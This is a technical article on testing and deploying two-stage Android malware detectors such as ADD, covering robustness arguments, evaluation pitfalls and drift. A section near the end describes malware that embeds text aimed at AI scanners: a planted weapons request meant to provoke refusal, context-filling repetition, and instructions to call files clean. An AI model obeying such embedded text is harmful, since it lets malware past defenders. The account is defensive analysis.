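2. If the answer is "not sure", look through every feature list within two changes of the app until the detector gives one of them a label, and use that label.

The search must find a list, because the original malware is within two changes of the input and the detector labels it. Any list it finds is at most 2 + 2 = 4 changes from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the classifier's answer is correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

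The search makes this classifier far too slow to use. With 10,000 yes/no features, there are about 50 million feature lists within two changes of an app and more than 10⁷⁴ within 25. Tramèr argues that the result still matters because nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust with unlimited computing time alone. The evidence suggests that the main limit is too little training data, and the construction needs no extra data. A claim of very robust detection should therefore be about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at half the distance.

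Tramèr applied this test to 14 published image detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy against changes as large as those that reduced the best known classifier's accuracy to 30%. Tramèr thinks weak attacks are a more likely explanation than an unrecognized breakthrough, since most of the researchers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

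The theorem applies to a second stage that defers suspicious apps, as PAD can, if the attacker can both add and remove features. It doesn't directly cover attackers who can only add them, because the search in step 2 may need to remove features to get back to the original app.

The argument becomes much simpler when a defender calls flagged apps malicious, as ADD does, because the two stages then act as one malware classifier. If this classifier flags every disguised version of a malicious app, it has classified all of those versions correctly. The argument doesn't require halving the distance or running a slow search, and it holds for any set of edits. Robustness is missing only on benign apps, which attackers have no reason to disguise.

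A claim about such a second stage can therefore be compared directly with results for hardened classifiers, at the same false alarm rate and against the same edits. AT-MaxMA caught about 35% of malware when the attacker could change 50 features. Anyone who reports that an undefended network with a second stage stops 95% of such attacks is claiming to have a classifier that catches nearly three times as much disguised malware as AT-MaxMA, and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

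High robustness is possible when the attacker's edits are limited. For example, the monotone detector MalSets resists every attack that only adds features. ADD might also benefit from the features that an attacker can't change. But an edit can lower the incompatibility score that ADD's encoders produce, and there is no proven limit on how low an attacker can push it.

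## What tests of these designs measure and miss

Researchers who test a second stage must choose the attacks, the malware and the false alarm rate, and many of the usual choices make the defence look stronger than it is. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in each. More than half the papers failed, at least in part, to consider attacks on the detector itself. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls found in them. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the list of pitfalls before designing an experiment.

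### Attacks that ignore the detector

Researchers usually test a second stage with oblivious attacks, which greatly overstated PAD's protection.

*TriScore* (2026) presents a detector of unusual images and reports results for four image classifiers. The table shows how often an attack fooled both the classifier and the detector when the detector was set to flag 5% of ordinary images. The weight λ sets how much effort the attacker's search puts into evading the detector, and it is 0 for an oblivious attacker.

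| Classifier | Oblivious (λ = 0) | Best λ tried | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 26.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 17.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% | 24.7% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% | 31.0% |

Swin-T looked safest in the test with oblivious attacks but was the easiest to evade, so even the ranking from such a test can be wrong.

The last column shows that an adaptive test can also mislead. At λ = 2, the search probably puts so much weight on evading the detector that it often fails to fool the classifier. A researcher who tried only that value would conclude that knowing about the detector makes attackers less successful against three of the four classifiers. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi reduce this risk by searching for a suitable weight for each app.

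### From NDASR to the attacks that still work

He, Cavallaro and Ji measure protection with NDASR, the fraction of previously successful attacks that a defence stops, because attacks succeed at different rates against different classifiers. But a defender also needs to know how many attacks still work:

success rate after = success rate before × (1 − NDASR)

On time-ordered data, the MAB attack succeeded in 62.08% of attempts against Drebin-DL. At the 1% setting, ADD stopped 47.89% of these successful attacks (its NDASR), which lowered the attack's success rate to about 32% (62.08% × 0.5211).

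The same calculation gives these success rates before and after adding ADD, on time-ordered data at the 1% setting:

| Primary classifier | AdvDroidZero | MAB | RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 64% → 12% | 52% → 14% | 61% → 15% |
| Drebin-DL | 71% → 26% | 62% → 32% | 63% → 34% |
| APIGraph | 73% → 30% | 58% → 25% | 64% → 27% |
| MaMadroid | 94% → 15% | 93% → 13% | 91% → 14% |

A higher NDASR doesn't always mean a safer system. Against AdvDroidZero, ADD had an NDASR of 84% for MaMadroid and 80% for Drebin, but more attacks still worked against MaMadroid because more had worked before ADD was added.

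He, Cavallaro and Ji also report NDASR for a test with the commercial scanners on VirusTotal, but with a looser definition of a successful attack. They counted an attack as successful if it reduced the number of scanners that flagged an app, so a drop from 40 scanners to 39 would count. On the time-ordered data, 805 of 1,000 apps met this definition, and ADD flagged about 96% of them at its 5% setting. Any particular scanner may still have detected many of those 805 apps, so the test doesn't show how many successful evasions ADD would stop for a customer of that scanner.

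### Two settings in one claim

He, Cavallaro and Ji introduce ADD as having an NDASR of over 95% in most settings. They then add that it catches about half of the malware the classifier missed while lowering the true negative rate by only 1%. Both statements have support in their results, but at different thresholds. They ran 24 tests at each of three settings, covering four classifiers, three attacks and two ways of splitting the data:

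| TNIR set at | Tests with NDASR above 95% | Range of NDASR | MAB success against Drebin-DL, time-ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 of 24 | 95–100% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 14 of 24 | 89–98% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 0 of 24 | 47–93% | 32.3% |

Twelve of the 14 successes at the 5% setting came from randomly split data.

With ADD at the 1% setting, about 30% of MAB's attack attempts on Drebin-DL still work. The two claims together imply about 3%, because they suggest that ADD stops 95% of MAB's successful attacks while flagging 1% of benign apps. Part of the gap arises because the threshold flagged only 0.38% of benign test apps. The only reported NDASR above 95% at the 1% setting comes from a VirusTotal test on randomly split data, where NDASR has its looser meaning.

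Tests should report both the attacks caught and the benign inputs wrongly flagged at every threshold. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* comes closer to this by reporting results at three operating points, for attackers who know the model and attackers who don't.

### Unequal false alarm rates

Any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more benign apps, so a fair comparison holds the false positive rate constant. The comparisons of ADD with FD-VAE and with adversarial training did not do this. The comparison with adversarial training would need to hold the total false positive rate constant, because retraining changes which apps the primary classifier flags.

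Giving every second stage the same nominal threshold doesn't give them the same total false positive rate. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi set each of theirs to 5%, but the total rates ranged from 4.28% for DLA to 10.63% for ICNN. Their 5% was a share of all validation apps, including malicious ones, whereas ADD's is a share of the benign apps that the primary correctly accepts. In both cases, the primary's own false alarms add to the total.

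Ponte and colleagues handle this better in their study of Windows detectors. They compared 37 versions of a multistage system and tuned each version's final threshold so that the whole system wrongly flagged about 1% of benign files.

For a second stage like ADD, a limit on total false positives fixes the TNIR that the defender can afford:

largest allowed TNIR = (limit − primary's false positive rate) ÷ (1 − primary's false positive rate)

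In the earlier example with 10,000 apps, Drebin wrongly flagged 156 of 9,000 benign apps, or 1.73%. Under a total false positive limit of 2%, the second stage could have a TNIR of at most 0.27%, which is stricter than any setting He, Cavallaro and Ji tried. Under a limit of 1%, the defender would have to make Drebin less sensitive to leave any room for a second stage, and Drebin would then miss some malware it now detects.

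### Which malware enters the test

He, Cavallaro and Ji started their attacks from malware that the primary classifier had correctly flagged. This makes sense for studying disguise, but it leaves out the malware that gets past the primary without any. A defender wants to know the share of all malware that the system accepts:

share accepted = (1 − recall) × (1 − FNIR) + recall × success rate after

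For Drebin-DL on time-ordered data, recall was 81% and ADD's FNIR was 30% at the 1% setting. If attackers used MAB only on the malware the primary flagged, the two stages together would accept 0.19 × 0.70 + 0.81 × 0.32, or about 40% of all malware. Without ADD, the primary would accept 69%. That is a large improvement, but a 40% acceptance rate gives a very different impression from the claim of 95% protection.

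The test also left out apps that crashed the editing software. MAB produced 388 disguised apps against Drebin-DL, and its success rate of 62.08% implies that only about 625 of the 1,000 attempts counted. About 202 of the 388 got past ADD at the 1% setting, which is 32% of the counted attempts but 20% of all 1,000.

Leaving out crashes here makes the attack look stronger and ADD look weaker. But if an attacker with better software could rebuild the other 375 apps, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 20%, if none of them evaded both stages, to 58%, if all did. The apps that crash the software may also be unusual in ways that affect the detector.

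Test results can also depend on where the apps come from. Arp, Quiring and colleagues trained a Drebin-style detector on benign apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores, then repeated the experiment with malware that also came from Google Play. Recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. In the original data, the web address of Google Play was one of the five features that counted most towards a benign label, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. A second stage trained on such a mixture might also catch disguised malware by recognising which store it came from, and this would no longer help when the malware and the benign apps came from the same store.

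### What 100 attempts can show

An attack that fails 100 times out of 100 could still have a true success rate of about 3%. For n failures in a row, the usual upper limit p is the success rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The researchers would need about 300 failed attempts and no successes to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. At least one of ADD's adaptive tests seems to have counted only 73 apps, and the limit would be 4% even if all 73 attempts failed.

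A 3% attack success rate matters if attackers can keep trying. Someone with 100 different malicious apps would expect to get three through.

Small samples also make defences hard to rank. Five successes in 100 attempts are compatible with true rates from about 2% to 11%, while 50 in 1,000 narrow the range to about 4% to 6.5%.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts using related malware often aren't. Apps from the same family share much of their code, so a detector that catches one disguised member will probably catch many others. A hundred apps from one family may therefore provide little more evidence than a handful. Ponte and colleagues attacked 700 malicious programs, 100 from each of seven categories such as ransomware and keyloggers, so no single category dominates the result.

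### A gain of 266%

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues say that DeepTrust outperformed its nearest competitor by up to 266% in the feature-space track of the Android competition. With 100 changed features, DeepTrust caught 19.92% of malware, which is 266% more than the 5.44% SecSVM caught. The same result is also a gain of 14.5 percentage points, or 15% fewer misses, since SecSVM missed 94.56% of malware and DeepTrust missed 80.08%. Drebin caught nothing, so the percentage gain over it would be infinite.

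The DeepTrust paper gives two figures for its gain over the next-best method under the attack on real app files, 217% in the introduction and 117% in the results. DeepTrust caught 77.68% of the malware in that test, which is 2.17 times the next-best method's 35.84%, or 117% more. The introduction therefore combines two ways of calculating a gain in one sentence.

The percentage gains also make the less useful result look better. On real files, DeepTrust led by 42 points and caught most of the malware. On feature lists, it led by 14.5 points and missed most of the malware, but its percentage gain was larger.

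### A protocol for testing a second stage

A better test would measure the share of attempts that produce working malware that both stages accept. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the attacks stay within their permitted limits, and reporting how often they succeed.

1. **Keep the data for each job separate.** Train both models on older apps and test them on newer ones. Use one set of benign apps to choose the second stage's settings and another to set its threshold. He, Cavallaro and Ji used the same calibration set to choose ADD's training epoch and its threshold, which could make the false alarm rate look slightly better than it is.

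2. **Fix the total false positive rate.** Choose a limit such as 1% before testing and tune every system to meet it, without using the test apps. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give a rule for setting a detector's threshold from n benign scores. For a false alarm rate α, sort the scores from low to high and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 benign apps and a rate of 1%, this is the 990th score. Then measure the total rate again on the test apps, because newer benign apps may score differently.

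3. **Sample from all malware.** Include apps that the primary already misses, spread the sample over many families, and use at least 1,000 apps. Report how many apps entered the test, how many the software could rebuild, how many still worked, and how many passed each stage. A rebuilt app that no longer works counts as a failed attack.

4. **Use three kinds of attacker.** An oblivious attacker targets only the primary classifier. A query-only attacker sees what the complete system returns and nothing else. A full-knowledge attacker has both models and searches for a low score from each. All three make only edits that leave the malware working, and have the same limit on the number of edits.

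5. **Count the best attack on each app.** Ponte and colleagues treat a program as having evaded the system if any of the attacks available to that attacker worked. The full-knowledge attacker can also use everything the other two tried, so success should never fall as knowledge increases. If it does, the stronger attacker's search is at fault.

6. **Attack each stage alone as well.** If an attack can't beat the second stage even when it ignores the primary, its failure against the pair isn't surprising. If it easily beats each stage alone but not both together, either few disguises satisfy both or the search is bad at finding them. More searches, with different weights on the two scores, would help to distinguish these explanations.

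Tests of separate stages can't replace a test of the whole system. Ponte and colleagues point out that such tests can underestimate robustness, because an early stage may disrupt an attack designed for a later one, or overestimate it, because attackers can concentrate on the samples that consistently get past every stage. In their most robust system, a list of known malware patterns stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know the patterns, and about 25% when the attacker did. Their attacks never used the complete system's outputs, because its emulator took seconds to check each file. They therefore describe their results as an upper limit on robustness. A second stage that only reads features, like ADD, is fast enough to attack directly.

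The protocol also needs controls, all tuned to the same total false positive rate and attacked in the same way:

| System | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Primary classifier with a lower threshold | Whether the second stage does better than simply raising more alarms |
| Second-stage model run on every app | Whether the primary contributes anything under attack |
| Single hardened model | Whether two stages are better than one well-trained classifier |
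| Both stages together | How much protection the design provides |

The lower threshold is the easiest control to run because it needs no new model. He, Cavallaro and Ji don't report this control, so part of ADD's benefit could come from the extra false alarms they allowed it. The hardened model could be AT-MaxMA, or Herzog and colleagues' monotone detector MalSets if attackers can only add material. Defenders who can't replace the primary classifier might still choose a second stage that performs worse than the hardened model, but they would know how much protection they lose by keeping the old classifier.

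*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* urges researchers to study complete systems in real use, not just isolated models. By that standard, a test of a second stage should include any allowlist, signature check or human review that affects the final decision. The extra work is manageable, since attacking 1,000 apps once at AdvDroidZero's ten minutes per app would take about a week on one machine, and several machines could share the job.

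## What goes wrong in use

Even a careful test covers only the apps and attacks that existed when researchers ran it. Once deployed, a second stage has to check newer ones, often after a newer primary classifier has accepted them.

### Malware from 2022

ADD was less effective on time-ordered data than on randomly split data because apps change over time (concept drift). This happened even though the test apps were at most a year newer than the newest training apps.

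He, Cavallaro and Ji also tested ADD across a much longer time gap. They took 1,000 malicious apps from 2022, four years after the newest apps in their main dataset, and altered them to evade the commercial scanners on VirusTotal. They counted an alteration as successful if fewer scanners flagged the app afterwards, which happened for 649 apps. The table shows the share of successfully altered apps that ADD flagged, both in this experiment and in the same experiment on malware from the main dataset.

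| ADD trained with | Data split | Older malware, 5% setting | Older malware, 1% setting | 2022 malware, 5% setting | 2022 malware, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Time-ordered | 96% | 85% | 76% | 60% |
| Drebin-DL | Time-ordered | 96% | 76% | 77% | 51% |
| APIGraph | Time-ordered | 96% | 78% | 78% | 55% |
| Drebin | Random | – | – | 79% | 53% |
| Drebin-DL | Random | 99% | 96% | 79% | 60% |
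| APIGraph | Random | 98% | 89% | 76% | 44% |

(The dashes replace figures that the paper prints identically for both Drebin rows. This is probably a copying error, because the printed 96.15% matches a whole number of apps out of 805, the size of the time-ordered sample, but not out of 819, the size of the random one.)

At the 1% setting, ADD caught only 44% to 60% of the altered apps from 2022. The versions trained on randomly split data had done better on older malware, but on the 2022 malware they averaged 52%, compared with 55% for the time-ordered versions. A high score on randomly split data therefore did not predict how well ADD would do four years later. Age may not explain the whole drop, since the 2022 malware also came from a different collection.

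That collection contains no benign apps, so nobody knows how many false alarms ADD would raise on apps from 2022. The threshold was set using benign apps from 2018 or earlier. If newer benign apps also score higher, perhaps because they use features that were rare in the training data, the 1% setting could flag far more than 1% of them. An operator could correct this without retraining by resetting the threshold on recent benign apps. But raising the threshold would also let more disguised malware through, so the 44% to 60% may be too high for a system that flags only 1% of recent benign apps.

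### Retraining recovers part of the loss

He, Cavallaro and Ji suggest retraining ADD's encoders regularly, but they didn't test this. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (May 2026) provides some evidence from ordinary malware classifiers. It covers seven types of classifier and Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The attack altered an average of about five features per app, chosen with a simple stand-in model.

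Accuracy under attack tended to fall further below its same-year level as the gap between the training year and the test year grew. The rank correlation between the length of the gap and the loss in accuracy was 0.56 to 0.76, where 1 would mean that every longer gap brought a larger loss.

Retraining had mixed effects. These are the results for classifiers that read permissions and intents, using apps collected from real phones:

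| Training data | Unaltered apps classified correctly | Altered apps classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier year, never updated | 86.1% | 59.6% |
| All earlier years | 87.4% | 61.5% |
| A sample of all earlier years, as small as one year's data | 86.5% | 64.2% |
| Latest three years only | 86.0% | 53.0% |

Training on the latest three years gave the worst accuracy under attack, although it hardly affected accuracy on unaltered apps. The small sample spread over many years did best, so the variety of the data seems to have mattered more than the amount. For classifiers that use counts of system calls, retraining on all earlier years reduced accuracy on unaltered apps from 78.2% to 69.3%. Operators therefore need to test a retrained model both with and without attacks.

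The study altered feature lists without building apps, and it didn't include a second stage. Its proposed explanation is that drift may move apps closer to the classifier's decision boundary, so a smaller change flips the label. If so, malware that starts near the boundary would need fewer edits to get past the primary, leaving fewer mismatched features for ADD to detect. HagDe, which flags apps that only just pass the primary, would also tend to flag more benign apps as they drifted towards the boundary.

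### Edits missing from the list

ADD counts a feature as fixed if no edit on its list changes it. He, Cavallaro and Ji assume the defender can know every possible edit, because Android's documentation sets out the rules apps must follow. But those rules allow many ways of rewriting an app, and researchers keep finding new ones.

ADD took its list from AdvDroidZero, an attack that only adds material to an app. *DroidBreaker* can also rename an app's components, encrypt its web addresses and disguise its calls to Android functions. ADD's near-empty apps can't reveal these feature-hiding edits.

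In the earlier example with two-number encoders, the attacker could change the spyware's permissions but couldn't move the point for its fixed features from (1, 4). An attacker who can hide the audio functions can move that point too, perhaps closer to the added permissions.

DroidBreaker's wider range of edits made a large difference against ordinary detectors. With ten queries per app, it succeeded 96% of the time on apps from 2018, compared with 69% for AdvDroidZero, and 85% of the time on apps from 2020 to 2022, compared with 11%. It changed about 330 parts of each app on average, whereas AdvDroidZero changed thousands. On a phone, 92% of its edited apps passed the check for working malware, compared with 56% (28 of 50) for AdvDroidZero. Anyone who used only AdvDroidZero on recent apps would have few successful evasions with which to test a second stage, and would learn little about stronger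 attacks.

Language models can also choose the edits. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025) describes LAMLAD, an attack that uses two of them. The first model adds one feature at a time to the malware's feature list, using Android's documentation. The second judges the whole list and explains its judgment, and the first uses that explanation to choose another feature. Once the second model labels the list benign, the attacker submits it to the real detector. LAMLAD succeeded up to 97.5% of the time against three detectors that read Drebin's features, and averaged about three attempts per app.

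LAMLAD may weaken ADD's second premise, that attackers choose the most effective features without regard to how well they fit the app. LAMLAD's second model processes all the features together and could flag a camera permission in a music app as out of place. That might lead the first model to choose a more plausible feature.

No published test has run either attack against a second-stage detector. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam tried only one defence, adversarial training. It cut LAMLAD's success rate by more than 30% on average, but well over half of the attacks still worked against two of the three detectors. They also never built the altered apps, so some of LAMLAD's feature lists may not correspond to working malware.

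A defender could add DroidBreaker's edits to ADD's list and repeat the sorting experiment. For edits that hide features, the experiment would need real malware instead of near-empty apps. *DroidBreaker* reports that, for Drebin, simple string matching is enough to work out which features each edit changes, so the update needn't be difficult. But each feature that moves to the changeable group leaves ADD with fewer features that the attacker can't change.

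### Scanners that keep their workings secret

ADD requires inside knowledge of the primary classifier, and a company that buys a commercial scanner usually has none. He, Cavallaro and Ji tested a workaround in their VirusTotal experiments. They trained ADD with a local classifier such as Drebin, then used the same encoders and threshold on apps altered to evade the commercial scanners.

The results on older malware look strong, but a drop of one scanner was enough for an alteration to count as successful.

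An app with no disguise can meet that definition. Android requires every app to carry a digital signature, and anyone who edits an app has to sign it again. In the DroidBreaker study, re-signing 100 malicious apps without changing their code reduced the average share of scanners that flagged them from 27% to 22%. For one family, Joker, the number fell from 23 of 70 scanners to 14. DroidBreaker's full attack reduced the average to 13%.

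Some of the altered apps in the ADD experiment probably counted as successes only because they had new signatures. Re-signing doesn't change the permissions and function calls that ADD reads, so if ADD catches such an app, it has detected the original malware rather than changes made to hide it.

Running ADD on the same apps before alteration could have separated these effects, but He, Cavallaro and Ji don't report doing this. They also don't report results for individual scanners. The high percentages are therefore weak evidence that ADD would protect a particular commercial product.

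### Text written for an AI reviewer

Some security teams now use language models to analyse suspicious files. A language model can work as a second reviewer, but it reads text the attacker wrote, and malware writers have started to exploit this.

*GuardBreaker*, which the security company ESET published in September 2026, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099 used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script contains a comment that asks for help building a nuclear weapon. The comment has no effect when the script runs. ESET concludes that the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

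Schneier (2026) had reported a similar comment about nuclear and biological weapons in June, in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*. ESET also mentions a package that repeats "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window. Another instructs the model to report the package as clean.

These attempts take little effort but are unreliable. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that no public report names a product that GuardBreaker has defeated. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) studied 84 samples from four malware families for the security group Cisco Talos. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The techniques are also spreading. At least four other attackers copied one comment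 word for word across nine scripts. The comment falsely claims that the script only generates prime numbers.

A language model that rechecks only accepted files can't cancel an alarm from the primary classifier, which limits the damage from a comment that makes the model answer "clean". If the model reviewed flagged files instead, such a comment could release malware that the primary classifier had caught.

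### When no answer counts as "benign"

When the second stage is a language model, a programmer might flag a file only if the model answers "malicious". The system then accepts the file even if the model refuses, crashes, times out or answers in the wrong format. Engineers call this failing open, because a file gets through when the check fails. The mistake is easy to make in a second stage because the primary classifier has already labeled every file benign.

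These failures don't require an attacker. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* (2026) compares 66 combinations of language model and reasoning setting for security work. It warns that even a very capable model may take half an hour to analyse a single log, or completely fail to format its output.

The remedy is to accept a file only if the reviewer returns an explicit benign verdict on all of it, and to escalate everything else to another tool or a person. BugsToday likewise says that refusals should trigger escalation, not approval. The reviewer also has to confirm that it read the whole file, since ESET warns that analysis tools may cut off long or oddly structured ones.

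Suppose the reviewer fails to give a verdict on a share q of malicious files and catches a share c of the rest. If the next check catches a share r of the files escalated to it, then:

share caught when failing open = (1 − q) × c

share caught with escalation = (1 − q) × c + q × r

Suppose the reviewer refuses to judge 35% of the malware it receives, as if all the successful runs in Fetterman's tests had ended in refusals. Suppose also that it catches 90% of the malware it does judge, and that escalation catches 85% of the rest. The system then catches 58.5% of the malware if it lets the refused inputs through, and about 88% if it escalates them.

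Escalation doesn't help if text in the file causes the model to return a confident benign verdict. Fetterman recommends designing the system to always treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. He also points out that manipulative text has to be in plain language to work, so defenders can always detect it. A simple search could look for it before the language model reads the file. Some legitimate apps contain instructions for their own chatbots, so a match is a better reason to escalate a file than to block it.

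Escalation also adds to the operator's workload. If the model fails on 1% of benign files, the operator has to review as many extra files as a TNIR of 1% would produce. ESET warns that attackers might push AI systems towards actions that need human review just to cause delays.

### Nearly every app gets the second check

In the earlier example with 1% malware, Drebin flagged 254 of 10,000 apps, so the second stage had to check the other 9,746. ADD adds little work when it protects Drebin, because it can reuse the features Drebin has already extracted and runs only two small neural networks. It adds more when it protects MaMadroid, because the system has to extract Drebin's features as well as MaMadroid's.

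A language model would be much slower. Checking the 9,746 apps one after another would take about 27 hours at ten seconds per app, or 203 days at half an hour per app, the slow case that Cisco Talos describes. A language model is therefore better suited to a third stage, examining the few apps that a faster second stage has flagged.

Users also have to wait longer. When the stages run in sequence, an accepted app goes through both, so nearly every honest developer or phone owner gets the longest delay. The operator can shorten the wait by running both stages at the same time. The second stage then unnecessarily checks the 254 apps that the primary flags, but this adds less than 3% to its work.

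### Updating the primary classifier

Updating the primary classifier can make the second stage out of date. ADD learns from altered feature lists that fool one classifier, and its threshold comes from benign apps that the same classifier accepts. After an update, the operator should generate new altered lists, retrain the encoders and reset the threshold. If the new classifier reads different features, the operator must also repeat the sorting experiment. HagDe needs similar upkeep because it relies on a substitute model that copies the primary classifier's labels.

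Improving the primary can raise the second stage's error rate. Suppose a primary wrongly flags 156 of 9,000 benign apps, and the second stage flags 88 of the other 8,844, for a TNIR of 1%. A better primary then accepts all 9,000. If the second stage flags 100 of the 156 newly accepted apps as well as the original 88, its TNIR rises to 2.1%. Yet total false alarms across both stages fall from 244 to 188. An operator who watched only the TNIR might wrongly conclude that the update had made the system worse.

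Testing the updated classifier and detector is likely to take longer than retraining them. One machine takes about a week to attack 1,000 apps, so an operator who updates the primary classifier every week would need several machines or a smaller test.

### What attackers can learn from verdicts

A combined verdict hides from attackers whether an edit has fooled the primary classifier, but small details of the output can reveal it. PAD, for example, returns "not sure" only when its malware detector has accepted the app, so an attacker who sees that result knows that only the second stage is left to evade.

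Response times can also reveal whether the primary classifier accepted an app. If the second stage runs only on accepted apps, a slow "malicious" answer suggests that it did. The operator can prevent both leaks by giving the same response to every flagged app and waiting until both stages have finished before answering.

Another defence is to watch for attackers who submit many versions of the same app. He, Cavallaro and Ji mention MalProtect, which checks the query history for signs of an attack. But DroidBreaker often succeeds within ten queries, which leaves little history to check. Its creators also suggest using it to develop attacks on such defences. LAMLAD doesn't contact the target until its own two models have chosen the features, so hiding verdicts or limiting queries wouldn't slow its search.
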